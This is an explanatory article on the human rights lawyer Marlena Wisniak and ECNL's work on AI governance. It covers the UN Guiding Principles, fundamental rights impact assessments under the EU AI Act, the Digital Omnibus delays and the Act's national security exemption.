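# Marlena Wisniak on human rights, civil society and the EU AI Act

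## Who is Marlena Wisniak, and what does a human rights approach to AI involve?

Marlena Wisniak is a human rights lawyer who works on artificial intelligence, surveillance and online platforms at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a human rights organisation in The Hague. ECNL works to protect civic space, meaning people's legal and practical ability to speak, assemble, associate and organise. Wisniak writes about how companies and governments should examine AI systems for harm to people's rights, and who should take part. Her work overlaps with ECNL's campaign over the EU AI Act, the 2024 regulation that bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others according to their risk.

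### Career

Wisniak holds law degrees from the University of Geneva and Stanford Law School and was admitted to the Swiss bar, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's biography, *Marlena Wisniak*. She led the civil society and academic portfolios at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies founded in 2016 to work with researchers and campaigners. At Twitter, she oversaw content governance within the legal team. In an interview with Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, she said she had worked on content moderation (a platform's decisions to remove, label, rank or leave up posts) since the early 2010s and "accidentally fell into AI in 2016" (Hendrix, 2025, *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation*).

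The order of her last few jobs is unclear because none of the biographies dates her job at Twitter. By March 2021 she was already Senior Advisor on AI and human rights at ECNL, according to Mozilla Festival's speaker page, *Marlena Wisniak* (2021), which lists the Partnership on AI as her recent post and doesn't mention Twitter. The undated Knight biography puts Twitter after the Partnership and describes the Twitter job as recent too. Either the festival page left Twitter out, or she went there after first joining ECNL.

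ECNL's *Team* page and Tech Policy Press' contributor page, *Marlena Wisniak*, now list her as Head of Digital. In July 2025, Hendrix still introduced her as senior legal manager.

### ECNL and its digital team

ECNL began by working on not-for-profit law rather than technology. It registered in Hungary on 19 June 2003 as an affiliate of the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), with support from the American aid agency USAID. ICNL's *Registration of ECNL* (2003) lists its priorities at the time as the laws that govern charities and associations, their finances, their legitimacy and the effects of EU enlargement, mainly in Central and Eastern Europe. ECNL now works in more than 28 countries, according to its own description in Just Peace The Hague's *European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL)*.

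Protest connects ECNL's work on charity law to its work on AI. People organise demonstrations online, and governments can shut down the internet, censor posts or film a crowd and identify the faces in it. ECNL's *Annual Activity Report 2020* (2022) treats these as threats to the same freedoms that restrictive laws on associations threaten. In 2020 ECNL contributed to General Comment No. 37, the UN Human Rights Committee's interpretation of the right of peaceful assembly, which covers assemblies that people organise or hold by digital means. It also represented a body of international non-governmental organisations on the Council of Europe committee preparing rules on AI, and urged the European Commission not to put global competitiveness ahead of fundamental rights.

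Wisniak believes the digital team started in 2020, and the activity report supports this date, since its first chapter is about AI. She told Hendrix that the team works chiefly on five rights: privacy, freedom of expression, freedom of assembly, freedom of association and non-discrimination. Freedom of assembly covers protest, and freedom of association covers the right to form and run a group. A single system can affect all five. For example, software that scans a crowd collects personal data, may misidentify some ethnic groups more often than others, and may discourage people from joining the next march or staying in the group that organized it.

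### States, companies and the UN Guiding Principles

Human rights treaties bind states. A government that has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights may restrict a protest only under a law, for a legitimate aim such as public safety, and no further than that aim requires. Software companies are not parties to such treaties, although their products may determine whether the police can identify everyone in a public square.

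The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) address that gap in three parts. States have a duty to protect people's rights, including against abuse by third parties such as businesses. Companies have a responsibility to respect rights, which at its simplest means doing no harm. People whose rights a state or company has breached need access to a remedy, through a court or some other procedure. Global NAPs, a reference site on business and human rights, summarises these parts as "protect, respect and remedy". John Ruggie, a political scientist at Harvard, led the drafting. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Principles unanimously in June 2011, as he and Sherman recall in *The Concept of 'Due Diligence' in the UN Guiding Principles*. The Principles are guidance and create no new obligations in international law, so a company that ignores them faces a penalty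 only if a national or European law requires the same thing.

The companies' part depends on human rights due diligence, a company's continuing work to find, prevent, reduce and account for its harm to human rights. Principle 17, in the text that Global NAPs reproduces as *Guiding Principle 17*, has four steps:

1. The company assesses its actual and potential effects on human rights.
2. It integrates the findings into its decisions and acts on them.
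3. It tracks how well its response works.
4. It communicates how it is dealing with the harm.

The first step of due diligence is often a human rights impact assessment (HRIA), a structured study of how a product or activity may affect people's rights. A company that commissions an HRIA and does nothing further has completed only that first step.

Under Principle 17, due diligence covers harm that a company causes, harm to which it contributes, and harm directly linked to it through its products or business relationships. The last two matter most for technology firms, because somebody else usually operates the product. *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end use*, a paper from the UN human rights office's B-Tech project, sets out what a company should do in each case. A company that causes or contributes to a harm should stop or prevent it. A company can contribute to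 harm even when a customer does the damage with its product. A company that is only linked to the harm should try to influence whoever is causing it.

Few firms can deal with every problem at once, so they need to prioritise. The Principles rank problems by severity. CADE's *UNGPs Compass for tech regulation* describes a guide that divides severity into scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it reaches) and remediability (how far anyone can put those people back where they were). Cost to the company is not one of these components. A UN interpretive guide, quoted in the Teaching Business and Human Rights Forum's *Human Rights Due Diligence*, defines human rights risks as risks of harming people's rights, "as against risks to the enterprise itself".

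### One system, two assessments

Suppose a company is about to sell face recognition software to a city's police, who will connect it to cameras over the square where most demonstrations take place.

The firm's risk managers list the risks to the firm: a lawsuit, a fine, bad press and engineers resigning. They estimate a 5 per cent chance of a €2 million fine, an expected cost of €100,000. The contract is worth €3 million, so the sale goes ahead. Perhaps the lawyers add a clause that makes the police liable for misuse, which lowers the firm's exposure but does not reduce the risk to people in the square.

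An assessment under the Guiding Principles starts with the people affected, such as marchers in a square where the police use facial recognition. If ten thousand people march and the software wrongly matches one face in a thousand to a list of wanted persons, the police stop ten innocent people. That is a serious harm, which better software would reduce. But if the police compare the faces with a national register of identity photographs, a flawless system gives them the name of everyone who came. The scale of that harm could be grave, because a civil servant could lose a job or a dissident could go to prison. Its scope includes all ten thousand marchers and anyone who stays home next time. It is also harder to remedy, because the police can release someone they arrested by mistake, but nobody can make them forget who was there. Greater accuracy makes this second harm worse, yet a firm that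 counts only its own losses would record the improvement as a reduction in risk.

The firm's response also differs. It might refuse the sale, remove live matching from the product, or write a ban on use at demonstrations into the contract and inspect the logs to check that the police comply. How much it must do depends on its part in the harm. A vendor that tuned the software for crowds appears to have contributed to the harm, while one whose general-purpose code reached the police through a reseller may only be linked to it, in which case its duty is to use what influence it has.

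The contrast is less stark in practice. The interpretive guide adds that risk to people "increasingly leads to" risk to the enterprise, and the Teaching Business and Human Rights Forum notes that good due diligence can also spare a firm reputational damage and financial loss. Campaigners tend to use this argument on boards of directors, and it works where the people at risk have lawyers, newspapers and a regulator on their side. Protesters under a government that controls all three pose no financial risk to the vendor. The rights approach also does not always lead to a conclusion against the police. If officers are looking for one armed man in the crowd, a narrow search under a clear law might pass the test of necessity, though lawyers who share all these premises can disagree about whether it does.

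The example also shows why campaigners prefer to speak of rights rather than fairness, the term much machine learning research has used to study social harm. A fairness audit of the cameras would typically compare error rates between groups. The software could pass with identical rates for everyone and still produce the list of names. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) notes that civil society organisations have tended to invoke human rights more often than fairness researchers have, and links this to the emphasis human rights place on participation and empowerment. It cites a Berkman Klein Center review of thirty-six sets of AI principles, in which civil society and intergovernmental bodies relied most heavily on human rights.

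### Wisniak's version of the approach

Wisniak treats the Guiding Principles as a minimum standard. The clearest early statement of this view is in comments that Wisniak and Vanja Skoric, a colleague at ECNL, sent to the US standards agency NIST on the second draft of its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. They asked NIST to ground its civil liberties section in the Guiding Principles and to propose levels for both the severity and the likelihood of harm. They wrote that a credible assessment should assess "impacts on people, not impacts on business". On practical grounds, they argued that companies already have an internationally recognised baseline and that a new framework gains legitimacy by building on it.

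The Guiding Principles already call for businesses to consult people they may affect. Wisniak and Skoric went further and wanted those people to help set the priorities and definitions of an assessment and help decide whether to deploy the system at all. Companies keep full control of that decision when they only consult people, and few give up any of it unprompted.

Her reasons have to do with power. In slides for a January 2022 webinar, *Introduction to AI and human rights*, Wisniak (2022) traced corporate control from software and data through hardware to venture capital. In response, she called for transparency, accountability and stakeholder engagement, which means involving affected people and civil society organisations in decisions about a system. The causes of exclusion she listed included these groups' limited resources and technical skills, corporate capture, and "human rights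 washing", the use of rights language for show. Human rights washing is a risk for her own method too, because a company can carry out every step of due diligence and invite the right people without changing anything.

### The EU AI Act in outline

The Guiding Principles depend largely on companies' willingness to follow them, whereas the AI Act is a law enforced with fines. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, each drew up amendments. The three institutions reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the Parliament and the Council adopted the final text in 2024.

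The Act sorts AI mainly by use. It prohibits some practices, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and live face recognition by police in public places outside a few listed situations. It classes other systems as high-risk because it considers them dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights in uses such as hiring, education, border control and policing. Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market and must manage its risks, check its training data, document it and design it so that humans can oversee it. The deployer, who uses the system, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it runs. Some deployers must also assess its effect on fundamental rights. In the example of the square, the vendor is the provider and the police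 are the deployer. Live matching during the march falls under the prohibition and its exceptions, while a search of recorded footage the next day counts as high-risk.

The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. It is mainly concerned with harm to people, so it partly overlaps with the Guiding Principles. Unlike the Principles, it relies on a list of dangerous uses that legislators decided in advance. This gives companies certainty but leaves gaps wherever a harmful use is missing from the list. Due diligence under the Principles applies to a firm whatever it sells.

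ECNL's *Integrating civic space safeguards in technology regulation in the EU* calls the Act the world's most comprehensive attempt to regulate AI and lists bans on predictive policing and on live facial recognition by law enforcement among its gains. This is a little generous. For example, the Act bans predicting that a person will commit a crime only when the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. ECNL does add that the final text has "far-reaching exceptions" in law enforcement, migration and national security.

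### Her work and ECNL's

Wisniak did not do all of this work herself. According to a speaker biography from CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection, her colleague Karolina Iwańska leads ECNL's work on digital rights in the EU, notably its advocacy on the AI Act. When Wisniak told Hendrix in 2025 that "we" had worked on the Act behind the scenes for five years, she was speaking for the organisation. ECNL's claim to have "contributed to the prohibitions" is plausible, but because it campaigned in coalitions, its contribution is nearly impossible to measure.

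Fewer texts carry her name. The 2022 slides are hers alone, and she wrote the NIST comments with Skoric. She is the primary author of *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, ECNL's 2025 report on using large language models (AI models trained on very large amounts of text) to moderate what people post. Isabelle Anzabi, a fellow, helped her review the computer science papers for it. *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), ECNL and SocietyInside's guide to involving affected people, is a collective work that drew on more than 300 individuals and groups. Amari Porter revised it under Wisniak's supervision. ECNL's unsigned statements on the AI Act show the organisation's position. As Head of Digital, she presumably contributes to the newer ones, but they do not show which arguments began with her.

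## What should an AI impact assessment do, and what does the AI Act require?

ECNL holds that an impact assessment is worth doing only while it can still change the decision to use a system. Once an authority has signed a contract and trained its staff, an assessment tends to become a justification for that decision. ECNL and its partners in European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, therefore spent two years pressing for the AI Act to include a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). "Fundamental rights" is the EU's name for the rights in its own Charter, which largely match those in international human rights treaties.

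They won the duty in the political agreement of December 2023. ECNL responded cautiously five days later in an unsigned statement, *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), because negotiators had not finished the text. It wanted the Act to set criteria for the assessment, for which it had already made detailed proposals, and it wanted the Commission to write guidelines with civil society. It also wanted deployers to publish their results and involve affected people, and it wanted individuals and organisations to be able to challenge a bad assessment. Without these measures, ECNL expected "human rights washing", a danger Wisniak had listed in her 2022 slides.

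### Article 27

Three groups of deployers must carry out a FRIA: public bodies; private organisations that provide public services, such as a private hospital that uses AI to decide which patients to treat first; and firms, mainly banks and insurers, that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. The current wording, as given in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, excludes AI for critical infrastructure such as road traffic and water supply.

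The duty also doesn't cover most private employers, as Lasek-Markey and Hogan point out in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (2025). This is a large gap because hiring counts as high-risk. The provider of the hiring software must still examine risks to fundamental rights, but it knows the product better than it knows any particular workplace.

The deployer makes the assessment before it first uses the system. It may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, or on one by the provider. It then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, by sending a completed template. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps carry out the Act, must supply the template. The deployer must update the information when circumstances change.

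Public authorities must also publish a summary of the results in an EU database. Banks and insurers don't have to, and entries on policing and migration go into a closed section, according to *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, ECNL's online course for campaigners. Anyone who wants a full assessment would have to request it under freedom of information law.

Enforcement looks weak. Lasek-Markey and Hogan note that the Act's article on penalties omits Article 27, so a deployer that skips the assessment faces no explicit sanction. Member states can set their own penalties, which may close the gap in some countries. People can also complain to the market surveillance authority, which partly meets ECNL's demand for a right of challenge.

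The Act does least to meet the demand for involvement. Article 27 does not require deployers to consult anybody. Only recital 96 suggests that they involve affected groups, independent experts and civil society, and it is part of the Act's preamble, with no binding force of its own.

### A benefits office fills in the form

Suppose a city pays housing benefit to 40,000 households and buys software that scores each claim for the risk of error or fraud. The city stops payment on any claim that scores above 80 while an investigator checks it. In a trial, the software flags 2,000 claims, of which 600 are wrong and 1,400 are correct. Recent migrants make up a tenth of claimants, but they made 500 of the 1,400 correct claims that were flagged.

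The table sets a thin answer to each item in Article 27 beside the kind of answer that ECNL's criteria would call for.

| Item | What the city might write | What ECNL's criteria would add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) The process in which the city will use the system | Software scores claims and investigators check high scores | Why the city needs AI, and whether clearer forms or random checks would do |
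| (b) Period and frequency of use | Every claim, for three years | A date for review, and grounds for stopping early |
| (c) People and groups likely to be affected | Claimants and their households | Recent migrants, disabled claimants and people in informal housing, with evidence from groups that know them |
| (d) Specific risks of harm to them | Late payment after a wrong score | Eviction, the stigma of a fraud inquiry and unequal error rates, each with its severity and likelihood |
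| (e) Human oversight | An investigator reviews each flag | Whether investigators have the time and authority to overrule the score |
| (f) Measures if the harm occurs | A complaints form | Back-payment by a fixed deadline, with a named official and a budget |

The city could defend the middle column as an answer to every item, though a demanding regulator might send it back. The right-hand column takes more work and depends on facts that the city may not have. For example, a migrant organisation could explain that the software treats different spellings of a member's name across documents, or several families sharing one registered address, as signs of fraud. ECNL uses a similar example to argue that a deployer cannot assess the risks accurately without consulting the people affected.

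Nothing in the list requires the city to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and item (f) deals with harm that has already happened. The software finds 600 wrong claims but also stops 1,400 correct payments. If the city kept paying during each check, most of those 1,400 families would get a worrying letter instead of missing their rent, and the city would have to recover some money later. ECNL would have the city compare these options, along with not using the software at all, before switching it on.

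### From a form to a decision

ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025) in December 2025, mainly for public authorities. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, and the researcher Michele Loi contributed much of its questionnaire. The guide has five phases:

1. The deployer decides who will carry out the assessment, whom they will consult, and which system and use they will study.
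2. The team works through scenarios of harm, rates their severity and likelihood, and chooses safeguards.
3. The deployer decides whether to go ahead given the risks that remain, and publishes a summary.
4. After launch, staff check whether the safeguards work and revise the assessment when circumstances change.
5. Consultation with affected people runs through all of this work.

The third phase adds the decision that Article 27 lacks. ECNL calls the temptation to reduce the exercise to a checklist "strong and inherently dangerous", and some evidence supports this concern. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden for its 2025 report *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence*. Many did not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically. Providers generally knew about privacy,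 data protection and discrimination but often overlooked other rights. For example, firms that sold software for testing children's reading often did not consider its effect on the right to education.

Many of the providers relied on human oversight as a safeguard. FRA cautions that overseers may trust the system too much or miss its mistakes, which is directly relevant to item (e). Its interviews do not show how common these failings are, and they took place before Article 27 applied to anyone. They do suggest that such organisations would fill in a blank form with little more than a paragraph on privacy and a promise of human oversight.

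Some industry groups wanted to drop the FRIA, and legislators came close to letting a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) replace it. EU law requires a DPIA for risky uses of personal data, so the city in the example would already need one. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position that ECNL helped to write, answers that the two assessments differ in scope. A DPIA covers harm from the processing of personal data, and in practice most organisations concentrate on data security. The city's DPIA would probably examine who can see claimants' bank records, but it might well overlook what happens to a family whose rent goes unpaid.

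In July 2026, the EU changed the rule on overlap between the FRIA and the DPIA. Under the original wording, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, the FRIA "shall complement" the DPIA. Where the DPIA already meets an obligation, a deployer may now cross-refer to it or copy parts of it into the FRIA. ECNL accepts this and had recommended cross-references in its own guide. The joint position is more cautious, because a deployer could cite its DPIA and skip everything else. That worry seems fair, since the duty carries no explicit fine, and much will depend on whether regulators read what deployers send them.

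### How to involve people

Wisniak's own contribution is easiest to see in the work on consultation. She supervised the *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0*, the 2025 revision of a framework that ECNL and SocietyInside first released in March 2023. They were responding to what ECNL's *Moving from empty buzzwords to real empowerment* (2023) calls "participation washing", or consultation for show. Both versions have three elements, all of which would apply to the benefits office.

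First, the organisation and the people it consults agree on a **shared purpose** that goes beyond the organisation's own interest. Claimants could share the aim "pay the right people on time", but "catch more fraud" would be the city's aim alone. ECNL and SocietyInside advise finding a senior manager to champion the work, and setting up an advisory board of insiders and outsiders before fixing the purpose.

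A **trustworthy process** has four steps. First, the organisation tells people what it cannot change, so that they can decide whether to take part. Second, it decides when to consult, preferably before design begins and again once the system is running. Third, it decides whom to consult, starting with those whom the system affects most and who have least influence over it. Fourth, it chooses methods that suit them. Amsterdam tested the framework on "scan bikes", which use image recognition in public spaces, and found that some residents preferred WhatsApp or email to the city's usual channels.

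**Visible impact** means that the consultation makes a difference and that participants can see it. Departments that may have to alter the product join at the start. Staff analyse the responses, record which suggestions they accept or reject, and tell participants why. They then listen to participants' reactions before final deployment and evaluate the whole exercise. In Amsterdam, a citizen panel asked for lights and recognisable stickers on the bikes and the city added them, though this was a small change compared with the question of whether to scan the streets at all.

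Developers told ECNL and SocietyInside that consultation would take twice as long and that they lacked the resources. Lindsey Andersen of Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy, suggests using the research that firms already do with their users. That would save time, but such research reaches customers, and people claiming benefits or filmed by police cameras often aren't customers. ECNL also says each developer should spend in proportion to its revenue.

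Consultation fatigue is harder to deal with. Potential participants complained that nothing changes and that they never hear what became of their input. The framework's remedies include payment, childcare, translation and a report back to everyone who took part. The framework also lets representative organisations speak for people who are hard to reach. But if every city and hospital takes this advice, the same few disability and migrant groups will receive hundreds of invitations, and paying them will help only if they can hire more staff.

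### The Discord pilot

ECNL tested the framework with Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, on how its safety team builds machine learning models to detect abuse and harassment, particularly of teenagers. ECNL's *From theory to practice* (2025) describes the consultations, which ran from June 2024 to February 2025. They began with digital rights technologists in Amsterdam, followed by campaigners from the Global Majority (Africa, Asia, Latin America and their diasporas) in Lisbon. Experts on AI and moderation then met at Discord's headquarters in San Francisco. Young people took part online in January and February, before a final session with Asia-Pacific specialists in Taipei.

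The work started while Discord was still developing ideas and designs. ECNL considers this its most important lesson, because early advice can shape a product rather than just patch it. But starting early also meant that participants had little to react to. ECNL was also able to discuss technical limits directly with engineers, whom companies often keep apart from campaigners.

Discord's *Designing safer player spaces with AI* reports the company hearing that insults that look aggressive to an outsider may be friendly banter within a team, while real harassment can slip past a filter. Teenagers explained that their slang changes weekly and that sarcasm can reverse a message's meaning. A moderation model trained on last year's messages could therefore penalize a joke and miss a threat.

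It is much harder to tell what the pilot changed. ECNL wrote that its input influenced several product areas but did not name them, and Discord said it was still reviewing the findings. Neither published outcome data, such as before-and-after error rates or a list of changed features. The pilot therefore remains unfinished under the framework's third element.

ECNL acknowledged an imbalance of power, since it could only make recommendations and depended on Discord to act on them. Grants from the Mott Foundation and the Omidyar Network paid for ECNL's work, while Discord covered venues, travel and payments to participants. ECNL also said there are many developers it would not partner with, because it doubts they would engage properly. The pilot therefore shows that a willing company can run such a process, but it provides little evidence about unwilling companies.

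*Proposing PaFRIA*, a 2026 preprint, applies similar ideas to Article 27. It proposes a participatory FRIA (PaFRIA) that follows the suggestion in recital 96 and helps deployers meet the binding requirements. The designers revised it over several rounds with deployers, affected users and experts. They found six clusters of tensions in the process and based their design principles on them. The proposal is usable, but the preprint's evidence is about how the team designed the process, and it is still unknown whether PaFRIA leads to fewer harmful deployments.

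Other groups have pressed for similar changes. In April 2025 the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) asked the Commission to consult the public on the official template. In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, written on behalf of IA Ciudadana, a coalition of 17 organisations, Russo Botero and Scott (2025) called for participation in FRIAs.

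### Standards and the Advisory Forum

Technical standards will determine much of what the Act means in practice. The European standards bodies write them for matters such as data quality and human oversight, and the law presumes that a provider who follows the official ones complies with the matching requirements. A deployer filling in items (d) and (e) of its FRIA will depend on information that providers prepare under those standards. Wisniak and Skoric raised a related issue with NIST when they asked that affected people help set an assessment's definitions, though few of those people can follow a standards committee for years.

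The Act gives civil society a role in its Advisory Forum, which ECNL calls the only formal body where it does so. The Forum advises the Commission and the member states' AI Board, including on standards, and the three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, have permanent seats on it.

The Forum started late. Applications closed in September 2025, and seven months later ECNL coordinated a letter of complaint, reproduced in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* (2026). The signatories argued that without the Forum, influence depended on contacts and proximity to Brussels, which groups working with affected communities often lack. The Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026, and they first met on 19 June, too late to advise on the guidelines on prohibited uses or on the year's main amendment to the Act.

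Karolina Iwańska represents ECNL on the EU AI Act Advisory Forum. There were more than 700 applications for the Forum's 174 places (FRA, 2026). ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) reports that 36 of the members chosen represent non-profit organisations. ECNL treats this fifth of the places as the share held by rights and public interest groups. The share could be lower, since trade associations can also register as non-profits, or higher if some academics side with these groups. In July 2026 the Forum still had no rules of procedure, so ECNL could not say whether the Forum's advice would have any influence.

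### The Digital Omnibus

The amendment that the Forum missed is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It has been in force since 27 July 2026. Besides changing the overlap rule, it softened the duty to train staff in AI, moved AI in machinery towards separate product rules and banned systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. It mainly postponed the high-risk duties, most of which were due to start on 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as benefit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

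Article 27, which requires fundamental rights impact assessments, was kept but delayed along with the other rules for high-risk systems. It covers only systems listed as high-risk because of their use, so it will apply from December 2027. The AI Office still has to produce the template for these assessments, which must now let deployers cross-refer to a data protection impact assessment. EDRi and its partners were still waiting for the template in June 2026.

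If a provider has sold even one unit of a model before the deadline, it may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Public authorities that use such systems have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The city could therefore buy its scoring software in 2027 and apparently put off its FRIA for three years. A bank with an equally old credit model seems to have no deadline.

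The argument for delay is that the EU was not ready to apply the rules. According to the regulation's preamble, standards were late and member states had not set up their authorities, which made compliance costlier than expected. Rules that nobody could interpret or enforce might have led to expensive paperwork and different practices in each country. Legislators also maintained that they were not lowering the level of protection.

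ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026) objects that the extra months will leave people exposed to systems the EU has already called dangerous and give providers a reason to rush those systems onto the market. The joint position adds that the Commission should have supplied guidance and funded regulators instead of reopening the law. It also criticises the Commission for relying heavily on meetings with industry and carrying out no robust impact assessment while preparing the changes.

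The need for time to prepare is a good reason to delay the providers' duties, which depend on technical standards. It is a weaker reason to delay Article 27, because a city can describe its claimants and plan for their complaints without standards, and a usable guide has existed since December 2025. Still, a FRIA in 2026 would have been incomplete, because item (d) requires the deployer to take account of information from the provider, and the provider's duty to supply it has been delayed to the same date as Article 27.

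## Which uses of AI escape the rules, and are the exemptions justified?

The Digital Omnibus postponed duties that will eventually apply. Other uses of AI will escape the Act even after December 2027, because the Act exempts them or makes exceptions to its bans. ECNL listed the exemptions that worried it most in a December 2023 statement. Most of its predictions came true, although the final Act has more safeguards than ECNL feared.

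### ECNL's predictions and the final text

ECNL warned that exceptions to the ban on live face recognition would probably enable mass surveillance. The Act's current wording, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows police to use it for three purposes. They may search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, try to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life, and look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

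The conditions are strict. A country must first pass a law that permits such use, and the police must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. A judge or independent authority must approve each use and limit its time, place and targets. In an emergency the police can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours and delete everything if it is refused. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person, so they cannot identify everyone at a march. But the cameras still have to scan every passing face to find that person. The amount of surveillance will depend on how often judges approve requests, which the Commission's annual reports should help to show.

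ECNL was right about emotion recognition. The Act bans software that infers people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Police and border guards may still use it, although the Act classifies it as high-risk. This distinction is hard to defend, because asylum seekers have less chance of avoiding the software than employees, who can at least look for another job.

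ECNL also expected the police to escape registration in the EU's public database. They do have to register most high-risk systems, but in a closed section that journalists and protesters cannot see.

Its last prediction concerned providers, who can decide for themselves that a system in a listed use is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. They can never use this exception for software that profiles people, so the benefits software in the earlier example would almost certainly remain high-risk. Nobody has to approve the decision in advance, but the provider must record its reasons, show them to a regulator on request and register the system. Without registration, outsiders would have little chance of finding out which systems to question. The Commission later proposed dropping this duty, but Parliament and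 the Council kept it in a simpler form, according to the legal briefing *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026).

### National security and Article 2

The broadest exemption, in Article 2, covers AI that a state or company sells or uses "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. In September 2023, ECNL warned in EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* that governments could "recycle" banned systems for national security. The final wording permits this because it exempts such uses from the Act's bans as well as from its duties for high-risk systems.

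"Exclusively" does narrow the exemption. If an intelligence service uses its own face recognition on the cameras over the square to follow a suspected terrorist cell, the Act doesn't apply. If it lends the system to the police to look for shoplifters, the Act applies and bans the search. A company that sells the same software to both must meet the Act's requirements for providers, but the intelligence service can still use it without following the rules for deployers. The Act's preamble covers all of these situations.

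### Prabu and Wisniak's argument

Wisniak makes her fullest case against the national security exemption in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, an article with Ashwin Prabu, a fellow at ECNL. Prabu and Wisniak (2026) point out that EU legislation doesn't define national security, so a government can attach the label to a system and avoid the bans, the impact assessment and public scrutiny. But the EU Court of Justice has developed a definition and a test, and they want courts to apply both to AI.

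The definition comes from *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), in which a French digital rights group of that name challenged rules that made telecoms companies keep records of all their customers' communications, including who contacted whom and from where. The Court defined national security as protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests. Threats to it include activities that could seriously destabilise a country, "such as terrorist activities".

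The Court also distinguished such threats from ordinary serious crime and public disorder. As the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou explains in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), crime and disorder are a general and permanent risk to public security, whereas a threat to national security must be unusually serious and either present or foreseeable. Vogiatzoglou adds that the distinction is hard to apply because nobody can say when a foreseeable threat becomes a permanent one.

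In *SpaceNet* (2022), two German companies challenged a similar law on keeping customers' data. The Court repeated that the threat must be "genuine and present or foreseeable" and required concrete circumstances to support it. A state may order companies to keep everyone's data only when these conditions are met, and only for a limited time.

Prabu and Wisniak want campaigners to bring cases that would extend these conditions to AI, so that a government would need a judge's approval, a time limit and evidence of a real threat. This would replace a standing exemption with a temporary one that the government has to justify.

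The test could make a difference in France. Since 2015, French intelligence services have been able to run algorithms on large sets of metadata to look for terrorists, and France later extended this monitoring to websites, messaging apps and web searches. A 2024 law added an experimental algorithm to detect foreign interference, which the parliamentary intelligence committee called an "omnipresent and lasting threat". That description sounds much like the permanent risk that the Court places outside national security. France could answer that particular operations by hostile states are concrete enough, but it would then have to produce evidence of them.

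### Do the rulings extend to AI?

Prabu and Wisniak leave open whether rulings about communications data extend to AI, but to some extent they already do. *La Quadrature du Net* also dealt with the automated analysis of telecoms data for signs of terrorism. The Court allowed it only during a genuine threat to national security, with review by a court or independent body. Those limits still apply when a state orders telecoms companies to run such an analysis with newer software.

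Cameras that an intelligence service owns and operates are a harder case. The Court could review the French rules because they imposed duties on private companies, and it left purely governmental activity outside EU law. Article 2 goes further and exempts national security work "regardless of the type of entity" that carries it out, which includes private contractors. Vogiatzoglou says this arguably contradicts the Court's case law, which would take precedence over the Act.

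A government could reply that the Court was interpreting privacy legislation, and that legislators may give a new law a narrower scope. It could also point out that the exception for live face recognition by police requires a "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable threat" of a terrorist attack. Legislators evidently knew the Court's test but left it out of Article 2. Prabu and Wisniak's best answer is that the Court was interpreting the term "national security" itself, so its definition should apply wherever EU law uses the term.

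Even if they are right about the definition, it may not help everyone, because the EU Charter binds member states only when they are implementing EU law. If a system falls outside the AI Act, a claimant can rely on the Charter only if another EU law applies. Data protection law will often apply, because security services get much of their data from companies or the police. It is less likely to help someone whom an intelligence service filmed with its own cameras.

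### Governments that invoked national security

Prabu and Wisniak give two examples of governments that cited national security to keep an algorithm secret, though neither system had anything to do with espionage or terrorism.

Spain introduced the BOSCO software in 2017 to decide who qualifies for help with electricity bills. Civio, a Spanish transparency group, requested the source code in 2018 to check whether the software applied the rules correctly. The government refused, citing national security among other reasons. Civio lost in two lower courts before the Supreme Court ordered the government in 2025 to provide the code.

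The ruling supports Wisniak's view that courts should examine such claims rather than accept them. It also shows how slow this is, since households had relied on the software for eight years by then. But the case was about access to information and did not test Article 2. A government could hardly argue that it uses software for electricity discounts "exclusively" for national security. BOSCO may not count as AI under the Act if it only applies fixed eligibility rules, because the Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs.

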